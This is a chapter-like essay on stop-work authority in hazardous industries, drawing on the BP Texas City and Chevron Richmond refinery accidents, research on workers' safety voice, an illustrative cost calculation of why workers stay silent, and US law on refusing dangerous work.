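A refinery unit can take hours to shut down, and restarting it is one of the most dangerous things its crew does. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the oil company Amoco studied 15 years of its own records and found that incidents were ten times more likely during startup than during normal operation. A needless shutdown therefore adds danger as well as cost, so a manager may have a good reason to hesitate before ordering one.

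BP took over the Texas City refinery in Texas when it merged with Amoco in 1999. On 23 March 2005, BP's crew there started up a unit that should have stayed off. Seven years later, staff at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, kept a leaking unit running for more than two and a half hours. CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) covers the Richmond accident.

### The tower at Texas City

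The Texas City unit included a 170-foot tower that separated raffinate, a liquid used in petrol and jet fuel, into a lighter and a heavier part. Pumps fed raffinate in near the middle of the tower, and a furnace heated it. Light vapour left through a pipe at the top. Heavy liquid left from the bottom through a valve that could automatically keep the liquid level steady. The startup procedure called for about 6.5 feet of liquid in the bottom of the tower.

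The level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower, so it could not register anything above about 9 feet. On the day of the accident, the crew pumped liquid in for over three hours with the outlet valve shut. The gauge reading fell as the liquid warmed. The CSB later calculated how much liquid was actually in the tower.

| Time | Level on the display | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
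| Night shift, before 5:00 a.m. | 9.0 feet | 13 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.7 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top into the vapour pipe, and its weight forced open three relief valves lower down. For six minutes the valves discharged into a drum with a stack open to the air. BP had no flare on this system to burn off what came out. The drum filled, liquid shot from the stack, and at 1:20 p.m. the vapour exploded, probably ignited by an idling diesel pickup. Fifteen contract workers died and 180 people were injured. All the dead were in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum, and none of them was involved in the startup.

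The crew had begun to correct the level half an hour earlier, but this made things worse. At 12:42 p.m. the board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, started opening the outlet valve because he was worried that no heavy liquid was leaving. When the hot liquid finally flowed out, it passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the cold incoming feed. The tower's contents swelled and overflowed, even though the amount inside had started to fall. Cutting off the feed would have been a more obvious way to stop, but according to the control records, nobody did that.

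### Chances to halt the startup

People at the refinery knew before the startup that three pieces of equipment were faulty. Operators had reported that the level gauge was inaccurate. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for several years. A valve for releasing pressure had not responded when operators tested it on 26 February and 22 March. Supervisors decided there was too little time to repair the gauge before the startup, which was the riskiest period, and planned to do it afterward.

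On 22 March, technicians were partway through testing the critical alarms when a supervisor told them to stop because the unit was starting up. He then initialled the procedure to show that they had finished. The technicians had a better case for halting the startup than anyone on shift the next day, because they could point to a required test they had not finished. Had they continued, they might have tested the tower's backup high-level alarm, which failed to sound that night. CSB (2005) said in its preliminary findings that the tower "should not have been started up".

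BP also had a formal review that should have delayed the startup until several people had signed off. A technical team was supposed to check the instruments, alarms, procedures and training, and confirm that everyone who wasn't needed had left the unit and neighbouring units. Senior managers then had to authorise the startup. For two years, the refinery had done this review after major maintenance, although it had not formally adopted the policy. But the area's process safety coordinator didn't know that the policy applied to this job, so nobody did the review. Clearing the area might have saved the people in the trailers even if the team had missed every fault in the tower. And because the unit would have stayed off without the signatures, the review didn't rely on a junior worker having the courage to stop the startup.

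The crew had a startup checklist with steps to confirm that there were enough staff and that someone had corrected any unsafe conditions. A trainee initialled both steps on his supervisor's instructions. He later said he had signed for many tasks without knowing whether anyone had done them.

The night shift put the first liquid into the tower and then stopped, leaving the day shift to continue, although the written procedure covered only a continuous startup. The night lead operator, who had done the filling from a small control room near the unit, left about an hour early without marking off the steps he had completed. The logbook in the main control room contained one line about his work: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." The day board operator took over from a colleague who had been running other units and could tell him little more. The day supervisor who knew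 the unit arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift.

That morning the shift directors' meeting, which had the power to prevent the startup, decided against starting the tower. The reason was unrelated to the faulty gauge: the tanks that would receive the tower's heavy liquid were thought to be full. The decision never reached the crew, and the day supervisor told them to go ahead. No manager above his level has acknowledged authorising the startup. A decision to stop has to reach the person at the controls, and a meeting in another building is an unreliable way to communicate it.

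The supervisor left at 10:47 a.m. because of a family emergency, and nobody replaced him, although BP's guidelines called for experienced supervisors or technical specialists to help during startups. A second supervisor was on shift, but he had very little experience with the unit and was busy with the one next door. With nobody left on hand who met the guidelines, the crew had a good reason to pause and could have cited BP's document to support it.

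By then the board operator could in principle have subtracted the tower's outflow from its inflow and found that the level was rising. The controls showed about 20,000 barrels a day going in, and the outflow meter falsely read 4,100. Even with that false reading, the difference was almost 16,000 barrels a day, or about 83,000 gallons over three hours, more than half of what the tower could hold. But the screen that showed the outflow did not show the inflow, and the procedure neither asked for this calculation nor explained it. The operator was also responsible for two other units.

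The lower of the tower's two high-level alarms went off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion ten hours later. It had little effect because crews expected it. Operators often overfilled the tower on purpose, since running short of liquid could damage the furnace. The level had gone off the top of the gauge in 15 of the 19 startups since April 2000, and level and pressure had both stayed within their limits in only one. An operator who stopped work over a high level would have been objecting to what his most experienced colleagues usually did.

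### Tired people and a shrinking budget

The CSB found that BP had too few people on the job. A staffing assessment had recommended a second board operator for every startup of this unit, but BP did not assign one. Of the five operators working outside, two were trainees and a third had seven months' experience on the unit. Two experienced technicians who normally helped were working next door.

The operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Fatigue may help explain why nobody questioned a gauge that showed the level falling while the outlet was shut. But crews had handled the level much the same way in earlier startups, so fatigue can't explain most of what the operators did.

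The investigators traced the production pressure mainly to decisions by BP's top executives, which they said had damaged process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases). BP aimed to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005, while much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair. The central training department shrank from 28 people to eight, and operators had no simulator to practise startups on. In 2002, BP's engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, but BP chose a cheaper option. This is the clearest link between money and the deaths, because a flare system is designed to catch the liquid and burn the vapour. The pressure on the day was milder. Supervisors told people there was no time for a test or a repair, and this was enough to keep the work going.

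Some employees feared retaliation for reporting safety problems. The investigators also described a habit of marking requirements as met when they had not been, as the trainee and the supervisor had done.

BP's own investigation put more weight on the crew. EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reported that the company considered its employees' failure to follow policies and procedures a critical factor. Operators did depart from the procedure, for instance by leaving the outlet valve shut. But managers had certified that procedure as up to date every year, even though it didn't deal with the swings in level that happened in nearly every startup. They also had access to computer records of the deviations.

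At the CSB's urging, BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel examined the safety culture at all five of BP's US refineries and reported in January 2007. It was not asked to find the causes of the explosion. According to the CSB, the panel found serious process-safety problems at all of them, including "toleration of serious deviations from safe operating practices". It also found that BP relied too heavily on injury rates to judge safety, and that its board had not ensured that management had an effective system for preventing major accidents. Texas City had a very low injury rate before the explosion, but that rate mostly reflects everyday accidents such as falls and cuts, and can improve even when faults such as a broken gauge are not repaired.

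The CSB had closed 25 of its 26 Texas City recommendations by 2025, according to the workplace-health association AIHA (2025). The closures show that the recipients responded but do not show that refineries became safe. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) connects the accident with a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, one of the five refineries the Baker Panel had examined.

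### A leak in plain view

At about 3:50 p.m. on 6 August 2012, an operator on a routine round at the Richmond refinery found an 18-inch puddle under a pipe. Oil was dripping from the pipe's insulation, 14 feet above the ground, at about 40 drops a minute. The pipe carried oil at close to 640°F, roughly the temperature at which the oil catches fire in air without a spark. The operator saw that no valve could isolate the pipe from the rest of the unit, so stopping the flow completely would require shutting down the whole unit.

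The operator's supervisor and the shift team leader thought the leak was serious, but not serious enough to justify a shutdown. They called the refinery's fire department, and the shift team leader later had the flow reduced. Over the next two hours, about 40 people came to the site of the leak. Inspectors told them that corrosion was thinning the pipe but that, based on measurements from two months earlier, it would last until 2016. The group concluded that something local, such as rubbing against a support, had made a hole, and hoped to seal it with a clamp.

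The inspectors had the wrong information about the section of pipe that leaked. Sulphur in hot oil corrodes carbon steel, and can do so up to 16 times faster if the steel contains very little silicon. The leaking section was 52 inches long and had almost none. Inspectors had historically measured fittings that contained more silicon and had corroded much less. Chevron's corrosion specialists had recommended in 2009 that its refineries measure every piece of such pipes, but the group that planned maintenance at Richmond turned the work down. In 2011 an engineer calculated a minimum safe thickness for a short stretch of the pipe, and an inspector mistakenly applied it to the whole line. The pipe then appeared fit to stay in service until the next major maintenance, so the cause of the visible leak was hard to see.

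The group decided to strip off the insulation to look at the pipe. Someone pulled at the insulation from the ground with a firefighter's hooked pole, but the pipe moved, so they gave that up. Investigators later found that the tip of the pole matched what looked like a puncture in the pipe. Contractors put up scaffolding, and two firefighters climbed it to cut away the metal cover. White vapour came out, and they carried on until oil-soaked insulation burst into flames a few feet from them. Colleagues put out the fire, the two men climbed down, and the fire crews used their hoses to blast off the remaining insulation.

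Oil was now spraying from the pipe. Managers decided to shut down the unit, which would take hours, but at about 6:31 p.m. the pipe ruptured. A hot vapour cloud engulfed 19 employees, some in the designated safe zone. Eighteen got out before the cloud ignited two minutes later. The last, a firefighter inside a fire engine, walked out through the flames in his protective gear. Six employees had minor injuries. In the following weeks about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

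### "I let the head operator handle the decisions"

Some of those present had wanted to shut the unit down much earlier. One told the CSB he had said that if they couldn't isolate the pipe, they ought to shut down. He then walked away "because I let the head operator handle the decisions". Another asked whether they should stop and think again, since the leak might be higher up than everyone assumed. A manager answered, "This is an emergency. We need it done right now." The employee said he gave up arguing because "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

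The investigators concluded that nobody had formally invoked stop-work authority. Chevron's policy gave it to any individual, so either man could have done so. But asking a manager whether the crew should stop the job is close to calling a stop, and at a refinery that took the policy seriously, the manager would have treated it as one. If a stop counts only when a worker uses the right phrase, a company can truthfully say afterwards that nobody called one.

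The two men also wanted to stop different things, one a process and the other, at first, a task, stripping the insulation. Stop-work authority suits tasks better than processes. The investigators found that people at Richmond had used it successfully when someone skipped a step in a procedure, wore the wrong protective gear or worked unsafely at height. A firefighter who refused to climb the scaffold would have protected himself, but the oil would have kept flowing through a failing pipe.

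Some of the firefighters also thought the oil was at about 130°F. It was about 500 degrees hotter, and the investigators believed that some firefighters would probably have spoken up if they had known.

The Richmond refinery had kept a leaking unit running before 2012. In April 2010, a pipe carrying hot jet fuel began to leak. Operators told management they had serious concerns about running the unit, but it stayed on for two days until the leak got much worse. Anyone who remembered this in 2012 had reason to think that voicing a concern would achieve little.

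The refinery had surveyed its employees on stop-work authority in 2008 and 2010. In 2008, 68% of operators and mechanics said they would stop anyone at any time if they saw unsafe work, while 95% said that was how it should be. The gap suggests that something other than indifference was holding people back. Between 2008 and 2010, the share of operators and mechanics who thought that stopping unsafe work could get you in trouble rose from 7% to 12%. Among managers and engineers, the share who would stop anyone at any time fell from 77% to 64%.

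The CSB called both changes statistically significant. This is doubtful for the managers and engineers, because only 47 of them answered in 2008 and the agency seems to have treated those answers as an exact baseline. A standard chi-square test on the published counts, which allows for chance in both years, suggests that a difference this large would occur more than a third of the time even if nothing had changed. The rise among operators and mechanics, from 27 of 389 to 44 of 365, is more convincing, but most of them still did not report that fear, and the second survey took place two years before the fire. The 93% favourable answers in Chevron's 2013 survey came after the fire and were to a different question, so they don't show that the problem went away.

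The investigators were sceptical of relying on stop-work authority in a situation like this. It is used when the other safeguards have failed, often in an emergency, and it depends on one person contradicting a group. They had made a similar argument after a fire killed four people at the Tosco refinery in Martinez, California, in 1999. Tosco's managers said their workers could have stopped the job. The agency replied that planning the job properly would have been more effective, because pressure to finish is greater once work has begun and contractors are standing idle.

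After the Richmond fire, Chevron wrote a procedure for leaks. It requires people who aren't needed to leave, and a group of operators, engineers and inspectors to meet at a safe distance and answer a list of questions, including how hot the fluid is and what might have caused the leak. It also lists situations in which the group must shut down the unit. The investigators said it would require a shutdown for a leak like the one in 2012. The *Deepwater Horizon* crew had no comparable criteria for their pressure test.

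### Three powers under California's rule

California adopted new safety rules for refineries in 2017, as Section 5189.1 of Title 8 of its Code of Regulations. The rules divide the authority to stop into three powers. Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. These employees may also recommend partly or completely shutting down a unit because of a process hazard. The recommendation goes to the qualified operator in charge of the unit, who has the authority to order the shutdown.

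The CSB had asked the state for a broader rule, one giving workers and their representatives the authority to stop work "perceived to be unsafe" until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator stepped in. Under the 2017 rule, a pipefitter who thinks a unit is dangerous can stop his own work but can only recommend stopping the unit.

There is a good case for that limit. Shutting down a refinery unit takes skill, and a badly handled shutdown can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The operator in charge knows how to shut the unit down and what else depends on it. Giving the power to an operator also takes the decision away from managers who are responsible for output. But everyone else then has to persuade one person, as Davidson had to persuade Sandlin on Claymore.

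At Texas City, the power to order a shutdown would probably have made little difference on the morning of the explosion. The board operator could have cut off the feed at any time, but his display showed the liquid level falling. It was also unclear whether he was in charge. The day lead operator was watching the same unit from another control room, and nobody had clearly given him responsibility for the startup either. California's rule might at least have forced BP to decide which of them was in charge.

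The other two powers could have done more good the day before. The technicians whose tests the supervisor cut short could have recommended keeping the unit off, and made that recommendation to an operator instead of the hurried supervisor. The trainee could have tried to refuse to sign for checks he hadn't seen, but he would have had to argue that initialing a form could reasonably kill someone, an argument that makes sense only in hindsight or to someone who already understands the tower. A fixed rule against starting up with a faulty level gauge would have protected the people in the trailers better than any of the three powers.

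Richmond fits the California rule more closely, because people there saw a hazard, wanted a shutdown and looked to someone else to order it. A head operator with explicit legal authority would have found it easier to overrule the managers standing beside him, but the published evidence doesn't show whether he wanted to. The inspectors had just said the pipe was good for another four years, so an operator who believed them could reasonably have gone along with the plan to find the hole and clamp it. The legal power works best alongside something like Chevron's leak procedure, which doesn't depend on anyone guessing the cause correctly.

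Under California's rule, the firefighters could have refused to go up the scaffold, backed by the law as well as company policy, but those who believed the oil was at 130°F would have had little reason to refuse. The man who gave his opinion and walked away had already done what the second power allows, and the rule would still have let him leave the decision to the head operator, as he did in 2012.

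## Why workers with the authority do not use it

The employee at Richmond who wanted the unit shut down had seen the danger and had stop-work authority under company policy, but he left the decision to the head operator. Researchers have tried to explain behaviour like his by asking workers about it, observing them on the job and staging small hazards in a laboratory.

For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) ran ten focus groups with liquefied petroleum gas workers in various roles. They concluded that whether workers stop an unsafe task depends on the circumstances as well as their willingness. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) lists some of the factors the groups raised: fear of how others will respond, disagreement about the risk, low credibility, inexperience and insecure work. Focus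 groups can reveal reasons that researchers had not thought to ask about, but they can't show how often each reason keeps workers from stopping work. People may also find it easier to tell colleagues that they feared the boss than that they missed the hazard.

### Hazards that look normal

Michael Fry, who now runs a subsea company, told a workshop that an incident happened in front of him on his first day offshore, and his supervisor asked why he hadn't done anything. Fry said he had been watching everybody else, and because they were just standing around, he thought what they were doing was normal. His story appears in *The Roles of Different Stakeholders* (2018), published by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body. It is one man's recollection, but a newcomer at Texas City could also have learned by watching coworkers that a high-level alarm meant nothing.

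The main safety programme on the *Deepwater Horizon* taught people to look for hazards such as falls and dropped tools rather than dangerous pressure in the well. Donald Holmstrom, a former director at the Chemical Safety Board, described the programme in the National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018). The crew took part mainly by filling in observation cards about how colleagues did their tasks, and Transocean counted the cards completed each day as a performance indicator. Workers had no part in writing procedures for unexpected results, such as the odd readings in the negative pressure test. On the day of the blowout, people on the rig were celebrating its record-low injury rates.

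Experience can make this worse. The National Academies' *Safety Culture*, a chapter of a 2016 report on the offshore industry, points out that accidents are rare and that people struggle to know which mistakes they nearly made. If a crew lifts fifty loads with a doubtful sling and it holds each time, the crew starts to trust it.

### Seeing the danger and saying nothing

Psychologists who study this kind of silence use the term "safety voice", which *Speaking up to prevent harm* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie) defines as speaking up about safety to prevent accidents and physical harm. Raising a concern is a smaller step than stopping work because it doesn't halt anything, so a worker who won't raise one is unlikely to stop the job.

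Most research had relied on people's own reports, so Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019), in *Walking the Plank*, staged a hazard. They laid a plank between two chairs, told volunteers it was too weak to hold a person, although it was strong enough, and watched whether they said anything. The first of three studies, with 129 participants, showed that the set-up could prompt people to speak up in ways researchers could observe. The second, with 69, examined silence. The researchers also assessed whether people were concerned, to separate those who were concerned but kept quiet from those who saw nothing wrong. Psych Safety's summary, also titled *Walking the Plank*, stresses the gap between what people say they would do about a hazard and what they do. This gap is a reason to be cautious about any survey in which employees say they feel free to stop work.

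About half the people in Noort's research withheld their concerns even when the consequences could be fatal, according to *Are you listening really listening*, by the British confidential reporting service CIRAS. Almost half of the 69 people CIRAS polled at a talk about listening thought that no more than 50% of their own staff would report a safety problem, though that audience may not be typical.

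The laboratory figure doesn't directly apply to a worksite. Volunteers may trust a university to keep everyone safe, which would make them less likely to speak up than they would be beside a real crane. But they also couldn't lose a job by speaking up, which could make them more willing to do so than workers are.

### Speaking up without being heard

Noort's doctoral thesis, *The Behavioural Nature of Safety Voice* (2020), covers 12 experiments with 1,222 participants. Noort also analysed transcripts of cockpit recordings from 172 aviation accidents between 1962 and 2018, with 14,128 turns of conversation, and found that crew members frequently raised safety concerns. He concluded that preventing harm takes someone who is concerned, someone who says so and someone who listens.

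Earlier research had found that differences in rank and poor listening discourage people from speaking up, but it relied on imagined or simulated situations. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) checked this against cockpit voice recordings and concluded, in its subtitle, that "speaking-up to power is not enough". It was not enough on Claymore either, where Davidson repeatedly raised a shutdown with Sandlin.

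The transcripts cover only flights that had accidents, so they leave out any flight that landed safely after the captain listened to a co-pilot's objection. They can't show how often speaking up works, but they make it hard to blame most accidents on silence. Co-pilots also have more reason to speak up than Noort's volunteers, because they are in the same aircraft as the captain.

If someone phrases a stop as a question, as one man did at Richmond, the listener still decides whether work stops, even though stop-work authority is supposed to make that decision depend less on the listener.

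Managers further up may never hear the question. Chris Beckett, a former chief executive of the drilling contractor Pacific Drilling, told the 2018 workshop that information gets filtered before it reaches the chief executive. In studies, senior executives consistently rate their organisation's safety culture more highly than middle managers and front-line staff do, according to the 2016 National Academies chapter. An executive who thinks people already speak freely has little reason to look for what stops them from speaking up.

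### Losing the next job

In workshops run by Platform (2023), a British campaign group, participants reported that employers had victimised offshore workers for raising concerns and given them the status "Not Required Back", which stops a contractor from returning to work for the same employer. Oil and gas companies in the North Sea had publicly promised to end blacklisting. Even a few cases could make a whole crew afraid to raise concerns, though Platform's account doesn't show how common the practice is, and people with a grievance may be more likely to attend such a workshop.

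American workers have described similar fears. In the National Academies' *Introduction and Themes of the Workshop* (2018), the speaker Rempel said that the structure and culture of the industry in the Gulf of Mexico can make workers fear losing their jobs if they speak up. Holmstrom quoted a worker who reported seeing colleagues fired because someone wrote a bad observation card about them. If that was true, the card programme gave workers who didn't want to get colleagues fired a reason to keep quiet about their mistakes. Holmstrom also took the 46% in the Transocean survey as the share who felt they could report their own risky mistakes without fear. That would make fear more common than the National Commission's version suggests.

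Most workers on drill rigs work for contractors, which makes it harder to establish common habits. The 2016 chapter argues that contractors and individual workers probably shape a rig's culture more than the oil company that hired them does. The oil company can promise that nobody will suffer for stopping a job, but a welder is likely to judge that promise by how his own foreman has behaved.

### Waiting for somebody else

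IRMI and Safety+Health, a workplace safety magazine, both mention the bystander effect, people's tendency to hold back when others are present. These are trade commentaries, not worksite tests, and they apply the term to two different problems. Fry took other people's calm as evidence that the job was safe. Someone else might see the danger but expect the supervisor to deal with it. Better hazard training could have helped Fry, but it would do little for the second person, who needs to know that nobody else is going to act.

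### Where stopping is ordinary

Havinga and colleagues studied a workplace where people often stopped jobs. During a three-month ethnography, Havinga went out with ten operators in six crews who repaired pipes for a water utility. On more than half of the days he observed, a crew stopped at least one job. Operators who worked alone handed almost half their jobs, in whole or in part, to another crew. They called the dispatch office, said what the next crew would need and moved on. They didn't have to convince anyone, and they saw these decisions as part of doing the job well.

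The official safety paperwork had much less effect. All but one of the crews said at least one checklist they used that day contained items that were impossible to comply with. Some ticked those items anyway, and others left them blank or put a cross. Havinga saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement. In that case, an operator who had not opened the checklist found that his job was inside a rail corridor and asked for a railway observer.

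An observer would make the job safer for whoever did it next. With the impossible items, however, the next crew would have the same tools and conditions, so stopping would only pass the problem to a colleague. This helps explain why operators at the most remote depot, who tended to hear what happened to the jobs they gave up, were the most likely to mention the burden on others. Crews were also reluctant to stop if customers had no water, if stopping would leave an open hole, or if no replacement crew was available for an urgent job.

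The study counted any decision not to finish a job as assigned, so many of its "stops" had little to do with danger. Some jobs were stopped because they would have run past the end of a shift or cut off water around dinner time. It is also easier to postpone repairing a leak that wets the grass than to halt work on a drillship that costs $1 million a day. The two studies of stopping are not entirely independent, since Andrew Rae worked on both. Still, the ten operators who stopped jobs routinely show that stopping doesn't have to take courage.

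### Who pays for a mistaken stop

A simple calculation helps explain why a sensible worker may stay silent when the company would want a stop. Let p be the probability that an accident will happen unless someone stops the job. C is the cost of a mistaken stop, compared with letting safe work continue. L is the cost of a missed stop, compared with stopping in time. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and continuing has an expected cost of p × L. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

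p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(C + L).

Suppose a mistaken stop costs a firm $40,000 and an accident costs it $20 million. The firm should want a stop whenever the chance of an accident is above 40,000/20,040,000, or about 1 in 500.

A contract welder who sees the danger from a safe distance pays none of the $40,000, but he may worry about losing his job. As ISHN's *Man down should we stop work* puts it, "No one wants to lose their job if the work stoppage proves unnecessary." Suppose a mistaken stop carries a 10% chance that the client won't have him back, and that this would cost him $30,000 in earnings. His C is then $3,000. Most of the $20 million would fall on other people, so suppose the accident would cost him $9,000, counting distress, lost work and a small chance of injury. His threshold is 3,000/12,000, or 25%.

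If the chance of an accident is 5%, the firm wants the worker to stop the job, but he is better off keeping quiet. The table shows how his threshold for stopping changes with his circumstances. All the figures are illustrative.

| Who decides | C | L | Stop if the chance of an accident exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | $40,000 | $20 million | 0.2% |
| Welder at a safe distance | $3,000 | $9,000 | 25% |
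| Same welder, 80% sure that someone else will stop the job in time | $3,000 | $1,800 | 63% |
| Same welder, expecting nine stops in ten to end in an unchanged restart | $3,000 | $900 | 77% |
| Same welder, with a 1% chance of losing his place instead of 10% | $300 | $9,000 | 3.2% |
| Welder in the path of the danger | $3,000 | $1 million | 0.3% |

In the third and fourth rows, L shrinks because his own stop is less likely to make a difference. The last row suggests why people might refuse a dangerous task of their own but hesitate to stop someone else's. But a low threshold won't help him if he misjudges p, as some of the Richmond firefighters did when they underestimated the oil's temperature.

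The $9,000 is the least reliable number, because most people would give up far more than that to save a colleague's life. If the welder values his colleagues' lives at $1 million, his threshold for stopping work from a safe distance also falls to 0.3%. But concern for others can also raise C, as it did for the water crews who didn't want to leave a colleague with the same job. The firm's threshold can also be higher. At a refinery, for example, restarting after a needless shutdown is risky, so C includes some chance of an accident.

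A poster saying "anyone can stop the job" may change very little, because the client is still free to hire somebody else if a welder stops work.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Training has been the usual answer, particularly in aviation, where crew resource management courses taught junior crew members to challenge their captains. Havinga and colleagues report that some of these programmes made people more willing to challenge superiors during training. But research has not found that the courses as a whole improve safety, in aviation or elsewhere. They may still help, since accidents are so rare that a modest benefit would be hard to detect. Without clearer evidence, though, training is a poor choice as the only remedy, especially if junior crew are already speaking up and captains aren't listening.

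*The sounds of safety silence* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) studied in the laboratory how interventions changed what people said about a hazard. According to Noort's thesis, different interventions affected different safety themes and stages of a hazard, so a single prompt is unlikely to fix everything. An experiment with random assignment is much better evidence of cause than a focus group. However, it measures what volunteers say soon after an intervention, which is weak evidence of whether a scaffolder will halt a job six months after a course.

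How managers respond probably matters more, although the evidence comes mostly from observation and experience. Operators at the water utility knew of colleagues who had stopped work because they were tired and had not been punished. One said that if you stop and ask for help, "people take you seriously". Weber's focus groups also said that support from managers and teammates made stopping easier. Neither study can separate the effect of managers' attitudes from that of everything else about the workplace, such as how little was lost by stopping.

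Larger studies have the same difficulty. The 2016 chapter cites several meta-analyses that link a stronger safety culture to safer behaviour and fewer accidents, and offshore research that links better staff attitudes to fewer hydrocarbon leaks. It treats culture as a cause of safer behaviour, which is plausible, but part of the link may arise because leaks give staff good reason to think badly of a platform's safety.

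David Walker, a safety manager at Halliburton, told the 2018 workshop that managers should teach themselves to thank anyone who stops work, even if that person is wrong. He said that one misplaced comment could destroy trust that would take months or years to rebuild. He had worked with four organisations that celebrated stops that cost them millions of dollars. His advice comes from experience rather than a test, but the calculation above supports it, because a worker's threshold for stopping work depends on what happens to him after a mistaken stop.

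Awards for stopping work often do little to reassure workers who are afraid of being wrong, because they go to people who turned out to be right. Routh reported that a safety network in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico, honoured Anthony Gonzales and four other workers for stopping work. Gonzales deserved the award, but monitors had already confirmed the gas leak he responded to. A company that wants to reduce the fear of being wrong should give an award to someone who had a good reason to stop a lift that turned out to be safe.

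Even a kind response can discourage workers from stopping work. In Safety+Health, a commentator named Bertolet suggests that employers move a worker somewhere more comfortable if he still feels uneasy, for instance at height, after they have found the workplace safe. But if the new job pays less or has fewer hours, his colleagues may learn that stopping work can get them moved to a worse job.

Anonymous reporting also lowers the risk to the worker. Holmstrom recommended it, along with protection for whistleblowers, based on his experience of accident investigations. It suits problems that develop slowly, such as the thinning gas pipe, because an engineer has time to look into a report. It can't replace a stop when a machine is about to hit someone, because a person who shouts "stop" is not anonymous. On a small crew, it may not hide the reporter's identity if only one person could have seen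 the fault.

Havinga and colleagues propose giving crews another way to get the job done. A company could set up a specialist team to take over difficult jobs, write alternatives into its procedures, or teach new workers when to hand a job over. The researchers saw this working at one utility but did not introduce it elsewhere and compare results. Of the remedies here, it is the most promising for workers who think stopping changes nothing, since they can see the job will go to someone better equipped. It would be expensive offshore, where a second crew may be a helicopter flight away.

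### Does the authority shift blame to workers?

Some safety professionals think stop-work authority mostly protects companies. James Junkin, who has investigated incidents for nearly 30 years, says in Veriforce's podcast *Paper Safety Is Not Real Safety* that companies cite the authority after an incident to shift blame to the worker who did not speak up. His test is whether anyone can name the last stop that cost real money. It's a good test, although Veriforce sells contractor-safety services and has an interest in telling companies that their paperwork isn't enough.

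Academic researchers have raised the same worry. Havinga and colleagues note that companies often ask workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work and can hold them to it after an accident. The 2016 report's chapter on safety culture repeats a warning that programmes to change workers' behaviour should not shift responsibility away from management or be a cheap substitute for making the facility safer.

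The calculation strengthens the complaint. A firm that lets clients drop workers who stop jobs is partly responsible for the welder's 25% threshold, so it can hardly blame him for not stopping work over a 5% risk.

The best reply is that the United Steelworkers union still bargains for the authority, though it doesn't want the word "obligation" in its contracts. Its local branch and the managers at Shell's refinery and chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana, developed a stop-work process together. The union defines the authority as a right to stop work until the potential hazard is "thoroughly investigated and abated", so a stop creates work for the employer. Weber's focus groups also found a formal policy useful because a worker could cite it as his reason for stopping instead of having to justify the decision himself.

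If workers lost the authority, companies could still blame them for accidents, as BP blamed the Texas City operators for departing from procedures. The critics are right to object to compulsory pledges and to accident reports that treat "nobody stopped the job" as an explanation. The Chemical Safety Board's proposals after Macondo would address part of the problem by combining stop-work authority with elected safety representatives and a way to bring unresolved disputes to the regulator. Investigators could also ask what happened to the last person on the site who stopped a job and turned out to be wrong.

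## Legal rights of workers and safety representatives to halt work

An employer can break its promise not to punish anyone for stopping work, so workers may need to rely on the law. Many countries let workers refuse their own dangerous tasks. Some also let a safety representative, chosen by colleagues or their union, halt other people's work.

### The screen at the Whirlpool plant

At Whirlpool's appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, conveyors carried parts overhead, and a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught anything that fell. To clear the screen, maintenance workers stood on its iron frames and sometimes on the mesh itself. Several had fallen partly through, and one had fallen all the way to the floor and survived. On 28 June 1974, while the company was fitting heavier mesh, a man fell to his death through a section it had not yet replaced.

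Whirlpool then banned maintenance workers from stepping on the mesh or the frames. Two of them, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, still thought the screen was dangerous and complained to the maintenance superintendent. On 9 July they asked the plant's safety director how to reach OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. He gave them the details but told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing. Deemer contacted OSHA that day.

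The next night their foreman walked on some of the frames, then told the two men to do their usual work on a section of the old screen. The order appears to have broken the company's own ban. They refused, and the company sent them off without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

The Labor Department sued on their behalf, and in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation that protected them.

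### What an American worker has to show

That regulation, section 1977.12 of Title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations, starts by denying that workers have any general right to walk off a job because it may be unsafe. It expects employers to correct hazards when someone points them out, and OSHA to inspect if they don't. It then makes an exception for a worker who has no reasonable alternative to either refusing the task or risking death or serious injury. He has to meet four conditions:

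- He refuses in good faith.
- A reasonable person in his position would conclude that there is a real danger of death or serious injury.
- There is too little time to remove the danger through the usual enforcement channels, such as an OSHA inspection.
- Where possible, he has asked the employer to correct the danger, and the employer has not done so.

FindLaw's version of *Exercise of any right afforded by the Act*, updated in January 2025, has the same wording on the last three. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* adds that workers should not leave the site merely because they have filed a complaint.

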